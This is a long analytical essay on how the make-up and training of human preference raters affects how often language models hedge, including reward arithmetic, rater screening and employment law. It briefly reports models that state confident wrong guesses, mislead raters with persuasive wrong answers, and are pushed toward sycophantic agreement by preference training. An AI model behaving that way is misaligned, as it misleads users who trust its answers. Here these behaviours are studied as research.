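Developers also train models by marking answers right or wrong, especially in mathematics and programming. The incentive to guess is the same as in a test, but the effect is more direct because each reward changes the model. Suppose a model guesses at a difficult question nine times and refuses to answer once. If one guess happens to be right, training makes that kind of answer more likely. The refusal earns no reward, so training never reinforces it, even if it was the most honest response.

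Such a reward also gives the model no incentive to report doubt, as noted in the MIT EECS article. This doesn't necessarily raise stated confidence, but it also doesn't correct a model that states 99% confidence in a wrong answer, so developers who want calibrated confidence have to add a separate reward.

One advantage of right-or-wrong rewards over preference labels is that a persuasive wrong answer earns nothing if the answer key is reliable. This may be why Wen and colleagues' models misled people far less when the reward depended on true correctness. Replacing raters with answer keys might therefore produce a model that guesses more but argues less persuasively for its wrong guesses.

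### Imitating confident text

A model can learn to state guesses as facts before it receives any reward. Someone who writes an obituary looks up the date of birth and then states it plainly. A model trained on thousands of obituaries learns to state birthdays the same way, even for people whose birthdays it has never learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

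They also show mathematically that a model will make such errors even if its training text contains none. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a well-calibrated model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but only if that training rewards the answer.

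Example answers written by people may teach the same habit. If an answer uses a fact the model hasn't learned, training on it teaches the model to make claims it has no basis for. But imitation probably isn't the whole explanation, because the base models Zhou and colleagues examined used more hedges than strengtheners, and the preference-trained versions did the opposite.

### How current models differ

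Models still hedge too little when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Only 2.1% were assertive, so nearly all the unhedged errors were plain statements. The models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right (24.7% against 11.1%). Hedges are a useful warning, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but unhedged answers were also unreliable, with 40% wrong.

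The models were no better at acknowledging unclear questions. When a question left out information needed to answer it, they usually either responded with a clarifying question or answered as if nothing was missing. Only 27 of 471 answers to such questions mentioned the missing information or stated the model's assumptions.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or a refusal. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that the lowest rate in autumn 2026 was 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

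A model can have a high guessing rate and still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on the test overall, answered 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% wrong. Those wrong answers were about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 4% for the two Gemini models. A model that knows little can have a low rate if it often declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, had a rate of 8%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

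We can't conclude from these figures that Google's raters are more comfortable with doubt than those of Anthropic, which makes Claude. The companies differ in their training data, their rewards for correct answers, their instructions to raters and their use of AI judges, and they publish too little about any of these for anyone to separate their effects. The test also measures whether a model answers, not whether it hedges, so a model that wrote "I think" before every wrong guess would have the same rate as one that never did.

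Changes over time also suggest that something other than raters' temperament affects how often models guess. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88% on an earlier version of the test. Artificial Analysis removed some easy questions in October 2026, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%. Intolerance of uncertainty and need for closure are fairly stable traits, and a company's raters are unlikely to have changed so much in a year. It is more plausible that Google deliberately changed what it rewarded.

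## How much could the make-up of the rater pool change a model?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained one model on labels from people high in need for closure and another on labels from people low in it. We can still roughly estimate how much two such models could differ. Some of the numbers below come from studies, and others are assumptions, marked as such.

### From many raters to one reward

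A rater's hedging penalty, on the reward scale, is *a* + *s* × *z*: the average penalty plus the trait slope times the rater's trait score. The reward model doesn't know who supplied each label. It learns one gap for everybody, which depends on the share of all labels that favour the plain version. If that share is $\bar p$ and the pool's mean trait score is $\bar z$, then

$$\text{learned gap} = \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} \approx a + s\,\bar z$$

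The approximation works because the logistic curve is almost straight near 50%. If *a* is 0.18 and *s* is 0.2, a rater one standard deviation above the mean prefers the plain version 59.4% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation below prefers it 49.5% of the time. Their average is 54.4%, almost the same as the 54.5% for an average rater. So the spread of the trait in the pool hardly matters, but a difference between the pool's mean and that of the people the model is meant to serve does.

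*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of people, from a representative one, which matches the population's proportions. Making a pool more diverse would barely change how much a model hedges unless it also changed the raters' average penalty for hedging. According to the paper, the right population depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the designers, they need not resemble the public. Even a perfectly representative pool would pass on the public's average penalty, *a*.

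### Keeping the lower-scoring half

If *a* is 0.18, the high-end figure from Zhou and colleagues' label counts, the plain version wins 54.5% of the time. No study has measured *s* for hedges, so the value used here, 0.05, is an assumption. With these values, each standard deviation increase in the trait raises a rater's chance of choosing the plain version by a little over one percentage point.

Now suppose a developer gives every rater a questionnaire and keeps only the lower-scoring half. If scores follow a bell curve, the mean of that half is 0.80 standard deviations below the original mean. The learned penalty becomes

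$$0.18 - 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.14$$

and the plain version now wins 53.5% of the time. The developer has turned away half the workforce and kept more than three-quarters of the penalty.

This selection would remove the penalty completely only if *s* were about 0.23. Raters one standard deviation above the mean would then choose the plain version 60% of the time, and those one standard deviation below would slightly prefer the hedged one. The only comparable measurement is for refusals, where Nahar and colleagues' data suggest the slope is unlikely to exceed 3% of the average penalty. The same proportion here would give an *s* of about 0.005. Refusals are a poor guide to hedges, but an *s* of 0.23 would be larger than the average penalty.

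The same arithmetic tests the claim that raters who dislike uncertainty created the penalty. If people in general were indifferent to hedges and *s* were 0.05, the pool's mean would have to be 3.6 standard deviations above the population's to produce a penalty of 0.18, and no ordinary recruitment process would select such a pool.

### When a few raters feel very strongly

The formula assumes that everyone's penalty is fairly small. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens more generally when the labels depend on something missing from the reward model's input, which they call hidden context. A rater's need for closure would be an example, as would their mood or reading of the instructions.

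They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. The result can differ from ranking answers by how much good they do on average, because a vote records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off. The majority slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the model learns to leave it out, even though the information would help the minority a great deal.

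The two rankings agree if raters' personal deviations from the average are distributed the same way for every answer. Dislike of uncertainty doesn't meet this condition, because it affects ratings of hedged answers but not plain ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has.

This limits how much a few extreme raters can affect hedging. Suppose 95% of raters are indifferent to hedges and 5% almost always reject them, with a penalty of 5. The average penalty is 0.25, but the plain version wins only 52.5% of the time, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.10. A stronger dislike among the 5% would barely change this, because they already choose the plain answer nearly every time. A few raters who strongly dislike hedges therefore affect the model less than a slight dislike shared by all raters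 with the same average penalty.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range reveals hidden disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels and 77% with the harmlessness labels, but only 53% with the two mixed. The method could show that hedged answers divide raters, but not that need for closure was the reason.

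They also suggest scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, which made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers. But if raters disagree more about hedged answers than about plain ones, this would lower the scores of hedged answers further.

### How training enlarges a small gap

A preference of 54.5% to 45.5% sounds too weak to matter. Training can make it much stronger. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual goal, which is to find the model π that maximises

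$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, rewrite the goal as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the formula. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match.

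If we compare the hedged and plain versions of one answer, *Z* cancels out:

$$\text{odds of hedging after} = \text{odds of hedging before} \times e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}$$

Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default. At that value, the odds of hedging fall by a factor of $e^{1.8}$, or 6.0, with a gap of 0.18, and by a factor of 4.1 with the selected raters' gap of 0.14. Dividing the gap by 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, which turns 1.2 to 1 into about 6 to 1. With a β of 1, a model that initially hedged half the time would match the raters' split after training.

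The table shows how often a model that starts out hedging half its answers would hedge after training.

| β | All raters (gap 0.18) | Lower-scoring half (gap 0.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 6% |

Selecting raters makes a visible difference at a β of 0.1, but β itself matters far more. Raising β from 0.10 to about 0.13 would preserve as much hedging as dismissing half the raters, although it would also weaken everything else the model learns from the labels.

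Developers' choices of β vary widely. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) treats 0.1 as standard, while *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports results for values as low as 0.002, which worked best. Some variants use a different scale. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a β of 5 for a method that first divides by the length of the answer, so this value can't be used in the formula above.

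The result also depends on how often the starting model hedges. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same formula for agreement with users' mistakes. It shows that the change in a behaviour is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the starting model shows that behaviour, so training changes a behaviour most when *p* is 50%. A model that starts out hedging 5% of its answers would hedge about 1% after training with either group of raters.

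Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward gaps predict behaviour. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user's mistake where the reward model favoured agreement, and reduced it where the reward model favoured correction. This supports the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

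Real training can change a model less or more than the formula predicts. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) found that a very small β also weakens each training step, so the model can stay close to where it started. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that standard preference training can keep widening the gap between two answers without limit. A pair with a single label might encourage this, because the data don't record that another rater would have disagreed. The factors of 6.0 and 4.1 are therefore best read as illustrations of how a small gap grows.

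### Adding the errors that raters miss

So far we have assumed that need for closure affects only how much a rater likes hedges. People with a high need for closure may also notice fewer errors, and accounting for that requires a second coefficient.

Let *a* now be the average penalty when the rater sees nothing wrong with the answer. Noticing an error makes the hedged version more attractive by an amount *K*. An average rater notices a share *d* of errors, and the share falls by *c* for each standard deviation of the trait. The average penalty for hedging a wrong answer is then

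$$a + s z - (d - c z)K = (a - dK) + (s + cK)\,z$$

The trait now acts through *s*, its effect on taste, and through *cK*, its effect on noticing errors. On correct answers, only *s* matters.

All the numbers here are assumptions. As before, *a* is 0.18 and *s* is 0.05. I assume the average rater notices half of all errors. *K* is 0.72, which means a plain statement loses three times as much on a noticed error as it gains on a correct answer. I take *c* to be 0.06, which is loosely in line with Nahar and colleagues' results. The product *cK* is then 0.043, almost as large as *s*.

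| | All raters | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for hedging a correct answer | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Share of errors noticed | 50% | 55% |
| Penalty for hedging a wrong answer | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Plain wording scores better if the model's chance of being right is above | 50% | 65% |

A negative penalty means that hedging a wrong answer earns extra reward. Selecting raters looks more useful here than in the first example, because it moves the point at which the model should start hedging by about 15 percentage points. Most of that shift still comes from the raters' taste. If selection only improved how well raters notice errors, the point would rise to 54%.

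These results depend heavily on the assumption that raters notice half the errors. If the full pool noticed only 21%, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did in ordinary texts, it would never reward hedging. If the lower-scoring half noticed 23%, the model would still do better with plain wording whenever it was more than about 15% sure.

The reward model must also be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, or it will learn the same penalty for hedging on both. *One Bias After Another* found that every reward model it tested scored wrong answers significantly higher when they were stated without hedging. In real reward models, then, the penalty for hedging seems to outweigh whatever they learned from raters' corrections.

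### An experiment that changed the pool

The closest real test of a rater pool's make-up concerns demographic groups and offensive content. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. They then trained models on one group's ratings at a time and repeated this with seven starting models.

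Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than models trained on Black participants'. An AI model did the scoring, but its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time. The differences were consistent across the starting models.

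These effects are modest, given that they come from replacing one group entirely with another. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more. Compared with no training, training on every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on the majority's verdict cut it by 15.8. This 8.4-point difference is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings.

How developers combine labels could also affect hedging. If five independent raters each prefer the plain version with a probability of 54.5%, the majority prefers it 58.4% of the time, and the penalty rises from 0.18 to 0.34. With majority voting among only the lower-scoring half, the penalty would be 0.26, still higher than the full pool's 0.18 without voting.

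### Measuring the trait slope

An experiment to estimate *s* would need trait scores and comparisons from the same people. Each rater would fill in the 15-item need-for-closure scale and a short intolerance-of-uncertainty scale, then choose between two answers that differ only in a hedge, over many such pairs. Some of the answers should be wrong, so that researchers can estimate both coefficients. Mixing in ordinary pairs would make the purpose less obvious. Because people with a high need for closure may follow rules more closely, only half the raters should get instructions about hedging.

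Nahar and colleagues have published their data and materials. Adding "I think" to a copy of each of their true and false answers would supply many of the pairs.

The number of people limits such a study more than the number of labels. Raters will differ in their taste for hedges for many reasons besides need for closure. Let τ be the standard deviation of these other differences and *M* the number of hedged-and-plain pairs each person judges. For an 80% chance of detecting a slope of *s* at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about

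$$N = \frac{7.85\,(\tau^2 + 4/M)}{s^2}$$

raters. More labels per person shrink 4/*M*, which is the randomness in each person's choices, but they don't shrink τ². The table assumes that τ is 0.5, so that about two-thirds of raters with average trait scores would choose the plain version between 42% and 66% of the time.

| Pairs per rater | Raters needed if *s* = 0.05 | Total labels if *s* = 0.05 | Raters needed if *s* = 0.23 |
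|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,040 | 20,000 | 96 |
| 20 | 1,410 | 28,000 | 67 |
| 50 | 1,040 | 52,000 | 49 |
| 200 | 850 | 170,000 | 40 |

Increasing the number of pairs per rater from 20 to 200 reduces the number of raters needed by 40% but requires six times as many labels. Even with unlimited labels per rater, the study would need 785 raters to detect a slope of 0.05. If *s* refers to the true trait, questionnaire error increases all these rater counts by about 15%.

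Researchers in other fields face the same trade-off. *Power contours* (2019), a guide for experimental psychology and neuroscience, gives an example in which extra trials stop helping after about 50 per person. *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials* (2021), on medical trials that test treatments repeatedly on each patient, finds that the total number of measurements needed falls as the number of patients rises, especially when patients respond differently from one another.

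A study with about 70 raters could test the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which the slope is large enough for selection to remove the whole penalty (see the last column of the table). Measuring a slope of 0.05 would take well over a thousand people.

Estimating *cK* would take more labels per person, because it depends on the difference between two noisy quantities, each rater's penalty on correct answers and their penalty on wrong ones. Asking raters directly whether each answer is correct would be a more efficient way to estimate *c*.

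### Could Twin-2K-500 help?

*Twin-2K-500* has need-for-closure scores for 2,058 Americans recruited through Prolific. The mean score was 3.52 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.65. A developer could use these figures as a rough benchmark for an American rater pool. If its raters averaged 3.72 on the same questionnaire, they would be about 0.3 standard deviations above the benchmark. With a slope of 0.05 per standard deviation, that difference would add only 0.015 to the penalty.

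The existing dataset has no preference labels, so it can't be used to estimate *s*. It also has no intolerance-of-uncertainty scale, although it includes measures of anxiety and neuroticism.

The participants themselves would be more useful. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first survey, 82% completed all four over about a month, but fewer would return now. Kirk and colleagues brought back 35% of PRISM's participants after two years. The same share here would be about 730 people, and if each judged 50 pairs, the study could detect a slope of about 0.06. Outside researchers would probably need help from the Columbia University team that ran the surveys to contact them.

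New recruits could easily fill in the short need-for-closure questionnaire, so the old scores alone wouldn't justify the trouble of inviting earlier participants back. The main advantage is that the surveys also measured vocabulary, reasoning, numeracy and overconfidence, among other things. Researchers could use these measures to check whether people with a high need for closure overlook errors because they know less. They could also invite only the top and bottom thirds on need for closure, which would cut the number of people needed by about a third if their scores hadn't changed since the surveys.

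A cheaper option is to use the dataset's "digital twins", language models each given one person's survey answers and asked to respond as that person would. The twins were 71.7% accurate on questions held back from them. People who answered the same questions again matched their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time, and random guessing was 59.2% accurate.

Twins would be a poor substitute for raters, however, because they differ from each other too little. About 45% of the real participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a risk of death, but only 4% of the twins did. Nearly all the twins also gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, so they would probably notice errors that the people they imitate would miss. And AI judges are often biased against hedges. If twins with high need-for-closure scores rejected hedged answers more often, that might only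 show how the language model portrays such people.

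## Should raters be selected or trained with these traits in mind?

A need-for-closure questionnaire takes a few minutes, so a developer could easily give one to every applicant for labelling work and reject high scorers. Scores are fairly stable, so one test might be enough for a whole contract. Screening would work even if raters later ignored their instructions. If Nahar and colleagues' result on accuracy holds up, screening would also remove some of the people who overlook errors.

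Screening a small team of raters in case it contains, by chance, too many people who dislike uncertainty would usually make little difference at the slope of 0.05 assumed earlier. About 40 people supplied all the labels for InstructGPT, and the average trait score of 40 people picked at random typically differs from the population's by only 1/√40, or 0.16, standard deviations. That changes the hedging penalty by 0.008. Keeping only the lower-scoring half of applicants would reduce the penalty more, but still by less than a quarter, and only if applicants answer honestly.

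### Applicants have a reason to fake

Applicants who know what the developer wants can lower their need-for-closure score by disagreeing with items such as "I dislike questions which could be answered in many different ways". Applicants who don't know may raise their score by trying to look like good workers. Someone hoping for careful, repetitive work would probably agree that clear rules and order are essential, and the screen would then turn them away.

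*A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) describes three earlier meta-analyses that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants gave themselves better scores, by averages of 0.30, 0.53 and 0.70 standard deviations. The difference was clearest for conscientiousness and for emotional stability, which is close to the opposite of what the intolerance-of-uncertainty scales measure.

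If some applicants exaggerate more than others, their order can change and the developer may pick the wrong half. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) cites a review which concluded that roughly 30% of applicants fake, give or take ten percentage points. Suppose that 30% fake well enough to get the lowest scores, and that their true scores are average. A developer who hires half of all applicants then takes every faker, plus the lowest-scoring 29% of the honest applicants. The new pool's true average is 0.48 standard deviations below the original one, compared with 0.80 if nobody faked, and the penalty falls from 0.18 to about 0.16 instead of 0.14. The real result could easily be worse, because people with low true scores have no need to fake, so the fakers' true scores may be above average.

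Researchers disagree about how much faking matters. Martínez and Salgado write that it makes questionnaires worse at predicting job performance. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, cite a meta-analysis that found no such effect. They also suggest that people need cognitive ability to fake well. A clever faker might do well in many jobs, but a developer couldn't infer from their cleverness whether they dislike hedges.

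Developers could make faking harder. Warnings can reduce it by up to half, according to *Evaluation of warning strategies to reduce faking during military recruitment* (Feeney, Goffin and colleagues, 2023), but threatening ones can turn applicants against the test. Developers could also use a forced-choice questionnaire, which makes people choose between equally flattering statements. Martínez and Salgado found that this format resists faking, though even in its most resistant form, faking shifted conscientiousness scores by about half a standard deviation. The usual need-for-closure scales ask for agreement ratings, so someone would have to write and test a forced-choice version.

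### What honest scores would select for

Honest scores might not help much either. In Rautu's tasks, need for closure did not correlate with how much evidence people requested, and in Nahar and colleagues' study, it was barely related to how much participants disliked refusals. Screening could also remove some of the best raters. In Szumowska and colleagues' experiments, people with a high need for closure followed instructions more closely than others when they thought the task was important.

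Selecting raters by their need for closure would probably shift the pool's politics too. *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions* cites a series of studies in which people with a higher need for closure held more conservative views. *Investigating Connections between Need for Cognitive Closure and Climate Change Concern* found that, among about 1,100 American students, need for closure correlated significantly with social and overall conservatism, but not with economic conservatism.

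The size of the shift depends on the correlation, *r*. If both traits follow bell curves and the developer keeps the half with the lower need for closure, the share of that half who are more conservative than the original pool's median is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Assuming a correlation of 0.2, selection would turn an evenly divided pool into one that is 44% conservative and 56% liberal. By the earlier estimate, the developer would shift the political balance by six percentage points but raters' preference for plain answers by only one. Raters' politics can affect a model, as Ali and colleagues found when they trained models separately on liberals' and conservatives' ratings.

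There is less evidence about religiosity. A developer could check whether the screen distorts the pool by asking raters directly about their politics and religion. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of the Prejudice Against Immigrants Scale (PAIS)* took a similar approach, giving the same people the 15-item need-for-closure scale, a seven-point political scale and four questions about religion. In the European Union, however, this check would create a legal problem. Political opinions and religious beliefs are among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* explains.

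### Anxiety questionnaires in hiring

The intolerance-of-uncertainty scales are riskier still, because clinical psychologists developed them to study anxiety. American employers may not give applicants a medical examination before making a conditional job offer. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) on the Americans with Disabilities Act, a psychological test is medical if it provides evidence that would lead to identifying a mental disorder. One example is a fictional test for characteristics that help identify excessive anxiety. If clinicians routinely use a test for diagnosis, an employer can't avoid the rule just by saying it wants to learn about tastes and habits.

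An intolerance-of-uncertainty scale can't diagnose anything by itself, so it may not count as a medical test, but it is close enough to the EEOC's example to be a serious risk. A need-for-closure scale is safer because its developers wanted to know how people form beliefs. In an *Informal Discussion Letter* (2001), the agency's legal staff wrote that tests of traits such as poor judgement and teamwork aren't medical and belong before the job offer, while tests of pathology, such as depression or anxiety, belong after it. The letter isn't an official opinion, and the 1995 guidance predates a law that broadened the definition of disability from 2009.

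A court case shows that the risk is real. Rent-A-Center, a chain of shops, required employees who wanted promotion to take nine tests. These included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to assess mental disorders. *ADA and Medical Examinations* (2006) reports that a federal appeals court found this use of the questionnaire unlawful in 2005.

After making an offer, an employer may give medical tests to everyone entering the same job. But if a test excludes someone because of a disability, the employer must show that the reason is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". That would be difficult because nobody has shown that people with low scores produce better labels.

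Many raters fall outside these rules. The EEOC says the laws it enforces don't cover independent contractors, and OpenAI hired InstructGPT's raters as contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Hiring contractors lowers the company's legal risk, but it doesn't make an anxiety questionnaire any fairer to the applicant.

European rules may reach further. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work, including online work, whether the workers are employees or self-employed. From the start of recruitment, these platforms may not use automated systems to process data on a person's "emotional or psychological state" or to infer their state of health. A labelling platform whose software rejected applicants for high intolerance of uncertainty would probably break that rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers need for closure, because a lasting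 preference for definite answers may not count as a "state". A developer that employs its own raters might not qualify as a platform.

Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Only four did so in time, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026).

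General data protection law already applies throughout the EU, and health data are another special category. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* describes a ruling by the EU's highest court that data belong to a special category if they are liable to reveal such information indirectly. A score from an anxiety questionnaire might therefore count as health data even if the developer only wanted to measure the rater's attitude to uncertainty.

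### Should raters stand in for users?

Some chatbot users want firm answers, and excluding them from the rater pool takes away their say in how a model talks to them. How much this matters depends on what raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles: raters can extend the designers' own judgement, provide evidence about some fact, or act as representatives with the authority to decide how a model behaves.

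InstructGPT belongs to the first type. Its designers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they set a "soft" cutoff that screened out raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If raters are meant to represent users, though, a developer has no more right to exclude people who want firm answers than people who want short ones.

This is a good argument about tone. If a model is almost certain of the capital of Mauritania, users can reasonably decide whether they want to read "I think". The argument doesn't extend to accuracy, because a wrong answer is still wrong even if most people prefer it. Someone who asks for a firm answer about a drug dose presumably also wants it to be correct.

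When a model sounds certain but is wrong, its other firm answers also become less useful, which matters especially to people who like firm answers and want to trust them. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an AI agent made five confident errors during the first 20 questions of a game. Participants who played with it scored worse than those whose agent was always well calibrated, and they kept doing worse in later rounds, when the agent's wording was reliable again.

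A developer can respect both arguments by dividing the decisions between two groups. Raters selected for skill could decide which answers are right, and a representative group could then choose the tone of those answers.

### Testing what raters do

Skill is easier to test than temperament. A developer can mix "seeded" pairs, for which it already knows the better answer, into a rater's ordinary work. Zhou and colleagues found a model confidently stating that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma. A developer could build three tests from that error.

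| Seeded pair | Better answer | What the opposite choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure it's Dar es Salaam" / "I think it's Dodoma" | The hedged one | The rater trusted the tone or didn't check |
| "It's Dar es Salaam" / "I think it's Dar es Salaam" | The hedged one | The rater penalises hedges even on errors |
| "It's Dodoma" / "I think it's Dodoma" | The plain one | The rater rewards hedges that aren't needed |

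Developers need all three kinds of test, because a rater who always prefers unhedged wording would pass every test of the third kind, and one who always prefers hedges would pass every test of the other two.

These tests avoid several problems with questionnaires. They are harder to fake, because the surest way to get a good result is to judge the answers well, which is what the developer wants. They also measure the hedging penalty directly, so they would identify raters who dislike hedges for reasons unrelated to need for closure. The EEOC allows employers to ask applicants to demonstrate job tasks before an offer, as long as the test isn't medical.

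A short test will misjudge many people. Suppose good raters choose the better answer 85% of the time and weak ones 70%. With 20 seeded pairs and a pass mark of 16, 83% of the good raters pass, and so do 24% of the weak ones. With 50 pairs and a pass mark of 39, 94% of the good raters and 14% of the weak ones pass. Raters may also take more care when they suspect a test, or become careless after passing one, so it makes sense to keep adding seeded pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends similar calibration tasks and regular audits for raters whose standards change over time.

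As of December 2026, no published study appears to have shown that raters who do well on seeded pairs of this kind label ordinary pairs better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives developers a reason to find out, citing studies that found error rates above 20% in many preference datasets and others in which such errors made the trained models worse. It also argues that existing methods of checking annotators' work are difficult to apply to preference data. One obvious difficulty is that many pairs have no objectively better answer, so a rater might do well on questions about capital cities and still judge advice about a difficult friendship badly.

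Agreement between raters, a common substitute for correctness, is a poor way to find out whether they penalize hedging. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group, who had supplied no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Neither figure shows whether the raters were right. Selecting raters who agree with the designers also passes on the designers' tastes, so a team that finds hedges irritating would hire raters who find them irritating too.

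Developers could also test how well raters know the limits of their own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues' game is a simple way to do this. Relying on a right answer earns one point, relying on a wrong one loses a point, and looking the answer up scores zero. If a player thinks an answer has probability *p* of being right, relying on it earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so looking it up is better whenever *p* is below 50%. Raters who score badly are relying on answers they should check, or checking ones they could trust. It seems plausible that people who do well would also judge a model's hedges sensibly, but this too needs testing.

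### Guidelines that say when to hedge

OpenAI's instruction to reward "epistemic humility" may have taught InstructGPT to hedge when it had no reason to. A better guideline would specify when a hedge is warranted, but raters can see only whether the model's answer is right, not how sure the model was.

This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because training combines many labels. If raters prefer the plain version of right answers and the hedged version of wrong ones, the model gets more reward for hedging on the kinds of question it often gets wrong, provided the reward model can learn which kinds those are.

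The wording of the guideline then affects how sure a model should be before it drops its hedges. If raters choose the plain version of right answers as consistently as they choose the hedged version of wrong ones, the model should drop its hedges once it is more than 50% sure. To raise that threshold to 75%, raters who choose the plain version of right answers 60% of the time must choose the hedged version of wrong answers 77% of the time. Developers who want a cautious model should therefore write a strict rule against unhedged errors and let raters follow their own taste when an answer is right.

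No published experiment appears to have measured how instructions about hedging change preference labels, so we don't know whether raters would follow such a rule. Researchers could test this by adapting the design of *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), in which participants compared routes through a simple grid world. Some first learned to judge a route by the rewards it collected, others by how far it fell short of the best possible decisions, and a control group learned neither rule. The researchers then measured how closely each trained group's choices matched its rule. If researchers replaced the routes with hedged answers and gave participants a need-for-closure questionnaire at the start, they could see whether training reduces the average penalty for hedging, the amount that penalty rises with need for closure, or both.

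### Making errors easier to notice

Raters could also judge accuracy and style separately. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety so it could give raters specific guidelines for each. A developer could similarly ask raters which answer is more accurate and then which reads better, and use style only to break ties on accuracy.

However, asking separate questions won't keep the two judgements fully apart. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers were asked specifically to mark errors, yet they missed most of the errors in assertive texts. Removing hedges and strengtheners from the copies that accuracy raters see would reduce the influence of wording, but any persuasive argument would remain.

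Those workers also had instructions to look facts up, so access to a search engine isn't enough. Showing raters the evidence may work better. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which warnings and relevant search results helped people recognise false answers. When EMBER's annotators had a reference answer, hedges barely affected their accuracy. A reference answer costs money to write, but it can be reused for every pair of answers to the same question.

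*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking, expert raters and retrieved sources where raters prefer fluent errors, but it doesn't report a test of them. Calculations using the previous section's assumptions suggest that these measures could matter a lot. If raters noticed 80% of errors instead of 50%, the threshold for dropping hedges would rise from 50% to 69%. Raters with a low need for closure also noticed more errors, but that raised the threshold only to 54%.

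Experts are expensive, and they may have professional habits of hedging that other people find tiresome. Developers could use them only for questions that ordinary raters can't check, and have a wider group rate tone.

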